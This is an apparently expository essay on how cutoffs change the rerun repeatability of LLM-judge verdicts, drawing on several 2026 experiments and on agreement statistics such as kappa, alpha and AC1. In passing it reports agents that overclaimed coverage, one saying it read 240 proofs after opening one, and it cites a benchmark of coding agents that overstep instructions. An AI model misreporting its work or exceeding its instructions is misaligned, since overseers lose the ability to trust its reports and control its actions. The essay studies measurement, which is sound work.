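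The canceling also depends on the noise being independent from item to item. Suppose a change by the provider lowers every score by 0.3 points. The pass rate then falls by roughly 0.3 times the density at the cutoff, which is 6 percentage points for the early chatbot and 0.6 for the improved one. Adding items wouldn't help, since their scores would all shift in the same direction.

Even independent noise can matter if the pass rate has its own cutoff, as it does in the pharmacy's release rule. If 8% of the 200 verdicts change between runs and the pass rate averages 91%, the pass rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The chatbot then reaches the required 90% in about 81% of runs. By the same $2p(1-p)$ formula, two runs disagree about whether to ship it 31% of the time. If the pass rate averaged 95%, they would almost never disagree.

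### Is the noise gone or just hidden?

For items well away from the cutoff, the cutoff effectively removes the noise from the result, because the noise can't affect anything that depends only on the verdict. The judge is still as noisy as before, though. *ProductWebBench* has stable verdicts but still reports a noise estimate with every graded score.

A cutoff increases the variation for borderline items, those close enough to it for ordinary noise to change the verdict. If a fail counts as 0 and a pass as 1, the variance of the verdict is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a pass. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this variance is largest near $p$ = 0.5 and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Before the cutoff, a standard deviation of 0.6 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 10. After the cutoff, the standard deviation is about 4% of the distance from fail to pass for a reply that averages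 8.3, but 50% for a reply that averages 6.5.

Whether verdicts are more repeatable than scores therefore depends on how much a small difference matters. With items spread as in the early chatbot, two runs give the same verdict about 86% of the time, exactly the same score about 42% of the time, and scores within a point of each other about 91% of the time. Someone who doesn't mind a one-point change would find the scores more repeatable. Agreement beyond chance, measured by statistics such as Cohen's kappa, can also fall when raw agreement rises.

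Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone how noisy the judge is either, because $p$ depends only on the ratio of distance to noise. A reply 0.6 points above the cutoff changes verdict 27% of the time if the noise is 0.6, and so does a reply 2 points above it if the noise is 2. The verdicts change equally often in both cases, although the second judge is more than three times as noisy as the first.

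Cole proves a general version of this for scores that follow bell curves. He tested it by stretching one judge's modeled scores to 1.5 times their original distance from the cutoff, for seven criteria on each of two sets of math and science problems. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail verdicts, but all of them affected the grades when there were three instead of two.

A third grade does cost some repeatability, because it adds another boundary for scores to cross. If the two boundaries are far enough apart, rerun disagreement is roughly the sum of the two:

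$$\text{rerun disagreement} \approx 1.13\,s\,(g_1 + g_2)$$

With a density of 0.2 at both boundaries, it doubles from 13.5% to 27%. Cole's advice to keep at least three grades is still sensible for anyone who wants to notice scores drifting toward the cutoff, but it makes the reported results less repeatable. Keeping the original scores alongside a pass/fail verdict would avoid this trade-off.

Noise hidden by a cutoff can also reappear when the evaluation changes. If the pharmacy raises its cutoff from 7 to 8, replies that average 7.5 go from passing fairly reliably to passing about half the time. The pharmacy would not have been able to predict this from its earlier verdicts.

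### Choosing the cutoff

According to the formula, an easy way to make verdicts repeat more often is to move the cutoff to a part of the scale with few items. If the density is 0.2 around a 7 but only 0.02 around a 5, lowering the cutoff to 5 reduces rerun disagreement from 13.5% to 1.4%. But the pharmacy's rubric reserves scores of 7 and above for accurate replies, so a pass at 5 would no longer mean that a reply is accurate. In the extreme case, a cutoff of 1 passes every reply in every run, so the verdicts repeat perfectly but carry no information about the replies.

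I would say that this objection is decisive when the cutoff has a meaning, but many cutoffs don't have much of one. 

Some cutoffs are just software defaults, like the 3 in Microsoft's Intent Resolution judge. If two cutoffs are equally defensible, it is reasonable to choose the one that gives more repeatable verdicts. The best cutoff would also vary by judge. Ayyagari's four judges gave the same set of answers average scores from 7.64 to 9.58 out of 10, so a cutoff of 8 is slightly above the lowest average and well below the highest.

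Exam designers often accept lower repeatability so that an exam can make the distinction it is meant to make. According to Wolkowitz and Smith, licensing exams tend to include many questions aimed at candidates who are only just qualified, because those are the people the exam has to separate. This puts more scores near the cutoff and makes the results less consistent, but they don't consider it a sign of a poor exam. They support an old rule of thumb that tests used for serious decisions should have more than 85% agreement, while allowing for good reasons to fall short. The early chatbot's verdicts would just meet that standard, since 27 of 200 changed between runs, which is 86.5% agreement.

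Reducing the noise makes verdicts more repeatable without changing what a pass means. Cheng, Liu and Behrens (2014) prove in *Standard Error of Ability Estimates and the Classification Accuracy and Consistency* that, for a given population and cutoff, a smaller measurement error across the whole scale guarantees more consistent decisions. By the approximation above, halving the noise roughly halves the disagreement. This assumes that the items' average scores stay the same, but changing a judge's settings can shift them. When the pharmacy lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the ibuprofen reply's scores became steadier, but its chance of a pass moved closer to one half. A clearer rubric might work better, for instance one that specifies whether leaving out a safer painkiller counts as a small gap.

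Medical researchers have long argued about cutoffs for continuous measurements. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help doctors treat patients, but warn that this simplicity has drawbacks in research. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that splitting a measurement into two categories loses more information than splitting it into several, and that different cutoffs can lead to different results. It particularly warns against trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the most impressive statistical result.

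The pharmacy could make a similar mistake by trying every cutoff from 2 to 10 on one pair of runs and choosing the one with the fewest changed verdicts. Part of that cutoff's advantage would be luck, so the next pair of runs would probably disagree more. It would be safer to choose the cutoff from the rubric before looking at the scores, then measure the disagreement on new runs.

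## Which verdicts change when a judge is run again

If a judge's noise is small compared with the differences between items, a rerun should change mostly the verdicts near a cutoff. Several experiments from 2026 reran an unchanged judge on identical texts. The changes clustered near the cutoff, but the share of verdicts that changed ranged from almost none to more than a fifth.

### Close comparisons change most

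The most detailed evidence comes from Yorke, who had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The answers stayed the same throughout, and the judge ran at temperature 0 on a fixed model version. For each prompt, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of five labels, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order.

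Yorke coded the labels from −2 to 2 and averaged the labels from the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a win for o3-mini, and zero as a tie. This again coarsens the results, from nine possible averages to three outcomes. If the judge slightly prefers GPT-4.1 mini in one order and calls a tie in the other, the average is 0.5, which counts as a win. If the slight preference becomes a tie on the next run, the average drops to 0 and the win becomes a tie.

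Three runs gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. These small differences moved it from 11th to 7th and back to 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models, because several competitors had nearly the same score. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. The winner and loser swapped places on only 2.0% of prompts, and all the other changes were into or out of a tie.

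Yorke then checked whether the changes came from close comparisons. A comparison's margin is the distance of its average from zero. Yorke took the margin from one run and counted changes between the other two. Taking it from one of the two runs being compared would have exaggerated the pattern, because a prompt that averages zero by chance in one run will probably have a different average in the next.

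| Margin in the separate run | Prompts that changed outcome between the other two |
|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Ties made up about 18.5% of the prompts, so by a rough calculation they account for nearly 40% of the changes.

The rate levels off at around 5% instead of falling to zero. One run is a noisy measure of closeness, so some prompts with a margin of 2 are probably closer than they look. A judge might also miss a serious error in one run and catch it in another. In an earlier round of the experiment, Yorke tested two competing programs on the three examples given in the prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, so this was clearly not a close comparison. Yet the judge gave the failing program a decisive win in May, then gave the opposite verdict in August with the same instructions.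 Those runs used an undated model name, so the model may have changed in between.

### How many verdicts a rerun changes

A rerun disagreement of 21.2% is probably higher than an ordinary evaluation would show. Yorke deliberately chose two models with a published result close to 50%, which produces many close calls. Each outcome also depends on two judge calls, either of which can change.

Ayyagari found lower figures with one call per comparison. Four judges compared answers from ten models against those of an older GPT-4 model, running each comparison ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, the verdict differed between two runs on 0.13% of comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and on 5.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%.

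Ayyagari also separates how many comparisons ever change verdict from how often the verdicts on those comparisons change. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons got more than one verdict over the ten runs. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the overall rerun disagreement of about 5%. The disagreement rate on changing comparisons was similar for all four judges, between 34% and 40% on Arena-Hard, so the differences in overall disagreement between judges came almost entirely from how many comparisons got more than one verdict.

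Of the comparisons on which Gemini's verdict changed across ten runs, half were split 7 to 3 or more evenly, and only about a quarter had a single dissenting verdict. Ayyagari treats the comparisons that changed as the close calls. This is plausible but slightly circular, because a comparison counts as close here only if its verdict changed. Yorke's separate run is better evidence that verdicts on close comparisons are more likely to change.

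The number of runs also affects these figures. A comparison that changes verdict once in fifty runs will usually look stable in ten. The share of items that ever changed is therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of runs, but the rate of disagreement between two runs means the same thing however many there were. The table gives both measures. Where a study reports only one, the other is an estimate from its published figures.

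| Judge and task | Runs | Items that ever changed | Items that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke: GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 3 | about 30% | 21.2% |
| Yorke: GPT-4.1, label only | 2 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Ayyagari: Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard | 10 | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| Overclaiming study: Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 8.9% | about 3–4% |
| Decision-model study: Jev on chemistry answers | 5 | 3.3% | about 1.3–2% |

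### A steadier judge with different verdicts

The label-only judge in the table comes from a second part of Yorke's experiment, which tested eight sets of instructions. They varied in whether the criteria were Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label, and whether the prompt described the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran every combination at least twice on the same day.

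Reasoning affected repeatability by far the most. Rerun disagreement was 17.7% to 21.2% for the four setups with reasoning and 2.0% to 7.0% for the four without. With Arena-Hard's own criteria and no task description, removing the reasoning reduced disagreement from 21.2% to 5.6%.

The label-only judge chose from the same five labels as before, so this result doesn't show that simpler verdicts repeat better. The judge no longer wrote out its reasoning, but it was also no longer told to write its own answer first or to correct errors in the two answers. Yorke therefore can't attribute the result to the missing reasoning alone. The result does fit the earlier explanation that rounding differences change verdicts mainly by changing the reasoning.

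The steadier judge's outcomes also differed from the default judge's on 41.6% of prompts. Some of that is ordinary rerun noise, which Yorke estimates at 13.4% by averaging the two judges' rerun disagreement rates, 21.2% and 5.6%, so the new instructions account for the remaining 28.2 percentage points. Most of the difference came from ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score fell by about 4 points.

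Some of the extra ties could come from averaging the two orders. Suppose a judge always slightly prefers whichever answer comes first. Each model then gets one slight preference per prompt, the two cancel, and every prompt is a tie. The judge's rerun disagreement would be zero even though it never compared the answers. Yorke doesn't claim that this happened, and with almost no human labels or checkable answers, the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate. But low disagreement alone is not enough reason to prefer the label-only version.

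After a smaller change to the judge's instructions, a team should rerun its old judge before attributing changed verdicts to the new instructions. Switching to the accuracy-first criteria, with reasoning, changed 26.9% of outcomes, but reruns alone would be expected to produce about three quarters of that change. Across all 17 runs, only 26.4% of prompts kept the same outcome every time.

### Probabilities that change and verdicts that don't

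*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports how often both the verdicts and the underlying scores changed, so it is the most direct evidence here of how much a cutoff improves reproducibility. Yorke's figures cover only the verdicts. The paper's specialized grading model, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The five runs on chemistry answers covered 819 items from the RiceChem dataset, each pairing a student's answer with one criterion, such as whether the student had explained where some extra energy went.

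The question had several wordings, and results are comparable only within one wording. One version, Jev Choice, divides the probability among "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", and the most likely option becomes the verdict. In the main runs the model never chose "cannot assess", so in practice the cutoff was a probability of about 0.5.

With this wording, 35.8% of items had exactly the same probabilities in all five runs. (The paper doesn't restate which dataset it means, but from context it is almost certainly RiceChem.) The probabilities changed at least once for the other 64.2%, but the verdict changed for only 3.3% of all items, so about 19 out of 20 items with unstable probabilities kept the same verdict. Every item that changed verdict had an average probability of "met" between 0.4 and 0.6.

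Two runs typically disagreed on even fewer items. Five runs make ten pairs. If an item's verdicts split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 do. A typical pair of runs would therefore disagree on 40% to 60% of the 3.3% of items with mixed verdicts, or 1.3% to 2.0% of all items.

This is a real gain, but "exactly the same probability" is a very strict test. A change from 0.912 to 0.913 fails it, though hardly anyone would care about so small a change. It would be more useful to count only the items whose probability moved by more than, say, 0.05, but the paper doesn't give that figure. The cutoff may have removed a lot of harmless variation.

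When a verdict near the cutoff changes, both the old verdict and the new one are usually little better than guesses. In a larger set of 8,392 chemistry items, using a slightly different wording, 46% of verdicts with probabilities within 0.1 of 0.5 were wrong, compared with fewer than 10% of those with probabilities within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

The same study ran two other judges twice. Perplexity's Decider, a similar grading model, returned identical probabilities for every repeated item in runs a few minutes apart, so a cutoff had no noise to remove. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary LLM judge running at temperature 1, gave the same verdict both times on 71 of 82 items, most of them on scales of three to five grades. Luna's 13% disagreement is much higher than Jev's 2% or less, but the larger number of grades may not be the cause, because the models and items also differed.

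### Why the overclaiming verdicts were so stable

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a judge sorted 774 agents' reports on unfinished file reviews into three categories. It classified each report eight times and chose the same category every time for 705 of them.

The design of the task probably explains much of this. Software listed the files each agent had opened, and the judge only had to compare the agent's claims with that list, using explicit rules for each category. The judge never received reviews in which the agent had opened every file. One case was easy to judge because the agent had opened 1 of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

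Yorke's judge had the much vaguer task of deciding which of two answers of similar quality was better overall, weighing helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and errors. The overclaiming study also used a strong judge with a high reasoning setting. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But the overclaiming study's result suggests that reasoning doesn't always make verdicts less stable, and that a precise question with the facts supplied can give repeatable verdicts without a cutoff.

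The 69 reports with mixed verdicts were mostly borderline cases. In 43 of them, the judge's verdicts varied between runs on whether the agent had claimed to read everything or had only failed to mention what it hadn't read. The two can be very hard to tell apart. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, after opening only 136 of them. The statement was true, because compiling a module doesn't require reading it, but it suggests that the agent had read them all. The study classifies it as a failure to mention the gap.

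### What happens when the cutoff moves

In all of these experiments, most verdicts were stable and the unstable ones were mainly close calls. But none of the experiments applied several cutoffs to one judge's repeated scores and counted how many verdicts changed at each. That would be the best test of whether a cutoff makes results more reproducible and how much its position matters. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

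Some of the published figures allow a rough comparison of two pass/fail lines applied to the same eight runs of the same judge. The three overclaiming categories range from admitting the gap, to not mentioning it, to falsely claiming full coverage. The study's headline figure counts the last two as misleading. With that line, the 43 reports that were labeled sometimes one and sometimes the other always fail, which leaves 26 of 774 reports (3.4%) with mixed verdicts. If only a false claim of full coverage counted as a fail, those 43 would have mixed verdicts, and some of the other 26 might too, for a total between 5.6% and 8.9% of reports.

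*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that grade how AI agents use software tools, shows a much larger effect. Its judges scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1. It compares different judges rather than repeated runs of the same judge, but a cutoff turns scores into verdicts the same way in both cases. The published breakdowns for two pairs of judges let us calculate how often each pair would disagree if 0.5 counted as a pass, and how often if it counted as a fail.

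| Pair of judges | Disagreement with three grades | Half marks pass | Half marks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B | 29.7% | 3.2% | 27.4% |

For the second pair, the lenient cutoff removes nearly all of the disagreement and the strict cutoff removes almost none. The judges mostly differed over whether an item deserved 0.5 or 1, and the strict cutoff falls between those grades, so it turns most of their differences into opposite verdicts. With the lenient cutoff, the judges agree only because they pass nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass 98.7% of the items, so its verdicts may not be much use to someone looking for faulty ones.

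Changing the categories or cutoffs can reduce disagreement between runs without eliminating it. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, collected nine LLM judgments on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. Two judgments of the same pair disagreed 7.7% of the time when the categories were "satisfied", "unsatisfied" and "contradicted", and 5.9% of the time when "unsatisfied" and "contradicted" were merged. Yorke moved the cutoffs outward, so that an average of 0.5 in either direction also counted as a tie. Rerun disagreement fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%, probably because many prompts were also close to the new cutoffs.

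A proper test might not need new judge calls. Besides comparing answers, Ayyagari's four judges scored 1,600 answers from 1 to 10, ten times each, on the MT-Bench benchmark. Ayyagari used these scores to see whether one model stayed ahead of another, but anyone with the data could apply every cutoff from 2 to 10 and count how many verdicts changed. If the bell-curve approximation is roughly right, disagreement should peak where the scores are most crowded. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 9.58, so its least repeatable cutoff would probably be 10, and a cutoff of 5 would look highly repeatable but fail almost no answers.

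## How agreement statistics change when scores become verdicts

If a judge passes 99 of every 100 answers, two runs will agree on at least 98% of the verdicts, even if they fail completely different answers. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two runs give the same output, makes such a judge look excellent. Several coefficients adjust for agreement that arises because a judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict, and papers about LLM judges use most of them. Converting scores to verdicts can lower these coefficients while raising raw agreement.

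### The coefficients, worked by hand

Suppose the pharmacy has its judge sort 20 replies into three grades (inaccurate, accurate with a gap, and complete) and then do it again.

| | Run 2: inaccurate | Run 2: gap | Run 2: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: inaccurate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 1: gap | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Run 1: complete | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The 16 replies on the diagonal got the same grade twice, so raw agreement is 80%.

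*Cohen's kappa* compares raw agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the judge handed out the same mix of grades at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In both runs, 10% of the grades were "inaccurate", 50% "gap" and 40% "complete". Two grades drawn at random from this mix match with probability 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4², or 0.42. The observed agreement was 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.66. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

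This version of kappa treats every mismatch alike. *Weighted kappa* gives bigger penalties to bigger mismatches:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items with grade $i$ in one run and $j$ in the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, commonly the squared distance between the grades. Four of the 20 replies moved by one grade, so the average penalty is 4/20, or 0.20. Random pairing would give an average penalty of 2 × (0.1 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 4), or 0.82. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.82, or 0.76. It is higher than ordinary kappa because no reply moved between inaccurate and complete.

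*Krippendorff's alpha* has a similar form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between runs on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two grades from the pool of all runs. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1, and for scores the usual choice is the squared difference. With squared differences, $D_o$ is again 0.20 and $D_e$ is 0.84, which gives an alpha of 0.76. $D_e$ is slightly higher than before because the calculation of alpha excludes pairing a grade with itself.

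The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates the share of variation that reflects differences between items, which is how the first section defined reliability. With $k$ runs, its simplest version is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_W$ is the average variance of the scores within an item and $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the items' averages. With the grades numbered 1 to 3, $MS_W$ is 0.10 and $MS_B$ is 0.758, so the ICC is 0.77.

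The last three coefficients are nearly equal for a mathematical reason. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), if both raters use the grades equally often, weighted kappa with squared distances equals an ICC except for a term that shrinks as the number of items grows.

### Two cutoffs with opposite effects

The pharmacy could pass every accurate reply or only the complete ones.

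| | Three grades | Pass if accurate | Pass if complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 42% | 82% | 52% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Both cutoffs raise raw agreement to 90%, because two of the four mismatched pairs of scores get the same verdict under each cutoff. But the lenient cutoff lowers kappa and the strict one raises it. With the lenient cutoff, only two replies fail in each run, and one reply fails in both. Two runs that failed 10% of replies at random would agree on 82% of verdicts, so 90% is not much better than chance.

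With so few failures, a single verdict can change an agreement coefficient substantially. If the reply that failed only in the first run had also failed in the second, kappa would have been 0.77 instead of 0.44.

A real example in NTNU's slides shows that whether merging categories appears to improve reliability also depends on the choice of coefficient. Two radiologists sorted 85 breast X-rays into four grades, from normal to cancer. Merging the grades into two categories raises their raw agreement from 64% to 85%. Ordinary kappa rises from 0.47 to 0.63, but weighted kappa with squared distances falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

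The weighted comparison is more relevant to a cutoff on scores. Unweighted kappa counts a small disagreement as heavily as a large one, so it makes a scale with many points look less reliable than it is.

### What a cutoff costs when scores follow a bell curve

*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) relates the reliability of a score to the kappa of a verdict based on it. Suppose the scores in each run follow a bell curve and the correlation between two runs, $\rho$, is 0.8. If the two runs have the same average and spread, $\rho$ is also the reliability of the scores.

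The simplest case is a cutoff at the median, so that half the items pass. Plot each item's first score against its second, and the points form an elongated cloud. Stretching the cloud into a circle turns the region where both scores pass into a wedge with an angle of 90° + arcsin(0.8), or about 143°. The region where both scores fail becomes a wedge of the same size. Together they cover 286° of the full 360°, so raw agreement is

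$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.795$$

Chance agreement is 0.5, so

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.8) \approx 0.59$$

For any other cutoff, Kraemer's formula needs a numerical integral. If a share $P$ of the items fails and the cutoff is $h$ standard deviations from the mean,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2\pi P(1-P)} \int_0^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-x^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{h^2}{1+x}\right)dx$$

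When 5% of the items fail, $h$ is 1.645 and kappa is 0.47. The table shows the results for four cutoffs on the same scores.

| Items that fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Failed items that fail again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.5% | 50% | 0.59 | 80% |
| 20% | 85.8% | 68% | 0.56 | 65% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 1% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 0.37 | 38% |

Raw agreement rises steadily down the table while kappa falls. When 5% of items fail, a company could truthfully report that 95% of its verdicts stay the same when the items are judged again, even though an item that failed the first time is about as likely to pass as to fail the second time.

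Kraemer also interprets kappa as the difference between the chance that a failed item fails again and the chance that a passed item fails the next time. In the 5% row, those chances are 49.5% and 2.7%, so kappa is 0.47. A kappa of 0 would mean that an item's first verdict doesn't help predict its second.

These kappas can fairly be compared with the original 0.8. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (Blackman and Koval, 1993) shows that several kappa-type coefficients for two categories are intraclass correlations, so kappa measures the reliability of verdicts in the same sense as the ICC measures the reliability of scores. Under the bell-curve model, a cutoff always lowers reliability, and lowers it least at the median. Even there, a score with a reliability of 0.7 produces verdicts with a reliability of only 0.49, because the cutoff discards real differences between items along with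 the noise.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 in five runs at temperature 1. Agreement between runs, measured by alpha with squared differences, was 0.91. If the scores followed a bell curve, turning them into pass/fail verdicts with a cutoff at the median would lower agreement to a kappa of about 0.72. That is only a rough guide, because scores on a five-point scale can't follow a bell curve very closely.

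Kraemer notes an exception. If items really come in just two kinds, a finer scale makes the results less reliable. Whether a reply mentions the risk of bleeding is close to a yes/no matter, so grading it from 1 to 10 would mostly add noise. The reply's helpfulness varies by degree, so a cutoff loses some information. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, urge researchers not to dichotomize continuous data, partly because comparing the resulting groups takes much larger samples to detect the same effect.

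### How coarse can a scale be?

In a 1924 paper on how coarse scales reduce reliability, the psychologist Percival Symonds recommended using seven grades. He accepted a drop in reliability from 0.91 to 0.90 in exchange for a scale that is easier to use, and considered a drop from 0.816 to 0.80 equivalent. Under the bell-curve model, a median cutoff lowers a reliability of 0.80 by 0.21, about 13 times the 0.016 drop Symonds accepted.

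*A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures* (Pemberton) tested four rating scales on 450 students. Each student used one of the scales to rate twenty policy proposals, then rated them again two days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.75 on the 5-point scale, 0.82 on the 7-point scale, and about 0.80 on the 9- and 11-point scales. Preston and Colman (2000) cite several later studies that also favored seven points. These studies tested people, who may find a long scale tiring or remember their earlier answers, so it would be risky to assume that seven points is also best for a language model.

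*The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated ratings from two raters on scales with 2 to 100 points and calculated the ICC. It was always lowest with two categories, rose steeply up to seven and hardly improved after that. For example, when the raters gave exactly the same rating 60% of the time, the ICC was 0.54 with 7 points and 0.59 with 100.

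However, the simulation generated new ratings for each scale, with raw agreement fixed at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, rather than collapsing one set of ratings into fewer categories. Two raters who pick exactly the same number out of 100 in 60% of cases must be judging almost identically. When the ratings are pass/fail verdicts, with passes and fails equally common, 60% agreement is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, and kappa is 0.20. Applying a cutoff to the first pair's ratings would raise their raw agreement above 60%, as it did for the pharmacy.

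The simulation shows that the same raw agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when there are fewer categories, so comparing 90% agreement on verdicts with 60% agreement on a ten-point scale can mislead. Cicchetti and colleagues conclude that researchers lose the most by choosing a two-category scale, but Kraemer's formula supports that claim better because it applies a cutoff to the same underlying scores.

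### When almost everything passes

The choice between raw agreement and kappa matters most when failures are rare, as they often are in safety evaluations. If a judge gives the right verdict 95% of the time, for good and bad replies alike, and its errors are independent between runs, two runs agree on 90.5% of verdicts regardless of how many replies are bad. Kraemer's formula for this case gives a kappa of 0.81 if half the replies are bad but only 0.45 if 5% are.

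Critics of kappa consider this unfair to the judge, whose accuracy hasn't changed. Kraemer points out that few medical tests are more accurate than this one, so a low kappa may simply mean that the condition is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their instructions, compares LLM judges with human annotators and reports a kappa of 0.85 for Gemini-3-Flash on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on others. It attributes the negative values mainly to the rarity of those violations, since a few disagreements about rare cases are enough to push raw agreement below chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because most items in its validation sets were meant to have the same label.

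Defenders of kappa reply that raw agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are when one category dominates. *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter, describes two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal but never the same ones. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, but kappa is −0.03. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of AI systems from two providers, 95.1% of classifications matched. Chance alone would have produced 93.0%, and the paper calls its kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

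Some researchers prefer coefficients that stay high when one category dominates. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes one called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for pass/fail verdicts with a pass rate of $p$, the chance agreement term is $2p(1-p)$ instead of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Another, PABAK, always sets this term to one half.

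With the earlier bell-curve scores and a 5% failure rate, kappa is 0.47, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.94. But if two runs each failed a random 5% of items, AC1 would still be 0.90, while kappa would be zero. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's chance term is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. In their example, both raters pass 90% of items and agree on only 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those pass rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

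Kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions on the same data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four systems that looked for debt covenants (conditions attached to loans) in companies' annual filings. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa for all six pairs of systems and lowered AC1 for all six. No change exceeded 0.016. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) therefore advise choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside it.

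Verbal labels make the confusion worse. A widely used scale from 1977 calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the scale's creators considered its boundaries arbitrary. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1. If scores follow a bell curve and 5% fail, the same verdicts would rate "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

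Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, argues that the effect of rare cases on kappa depends on how raters make their decisions. If raters are certain about 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones, and guess "positive" on the rest as often as positive cases occur, kappa is 0.80 whatever the share of positive cases. But if they have an 80% chance of being right about each case, kappa is 0.36 when half the cases are positive and 0.17 when a tenth are. Uebersax concludes that kappas from two studies may not be comparable even if positive cases are equally common in both.

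LLM judges are more like the first model than the second, because their verdicts change mainly on close cases. But the number of close cases varies between evaluations, so a kappa measured on one set of items is weak evidence of what kappa will be on another.

Both sides of the dispute have the arithmetic right, but a single agreement number combines how often passes repeat with how often fails do. With bell-curve scores and 5% failing, about 97% of passes repeat, but only about 50% of fails do. Reporting both rates avoids most of the argument. It would also help readers interpret the negative kappas in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Violations were rare, so a few disagreements had a large effect, but a kappa at or below zero also means that the judge and the humans flagged the same violations no more often than chance would predict. With so few violations, this could be bad luck, and only a set with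 more of them could show whether it was.

The value of agreement on passes depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of an aircraft inspection, where engineers should leave almost every box on a list of defects unticked and confirming that a defect is absent is part of the job. By contrast, they describe people who look at an ambiguous drawing of a rabbit or a duck and all agree that it contains no other animals. An auditor checking that a chatbot gives no dangerous advice is in much the same position as the engineers, while a researcher collecting examples of dangerous advice cares mainly about the fails.

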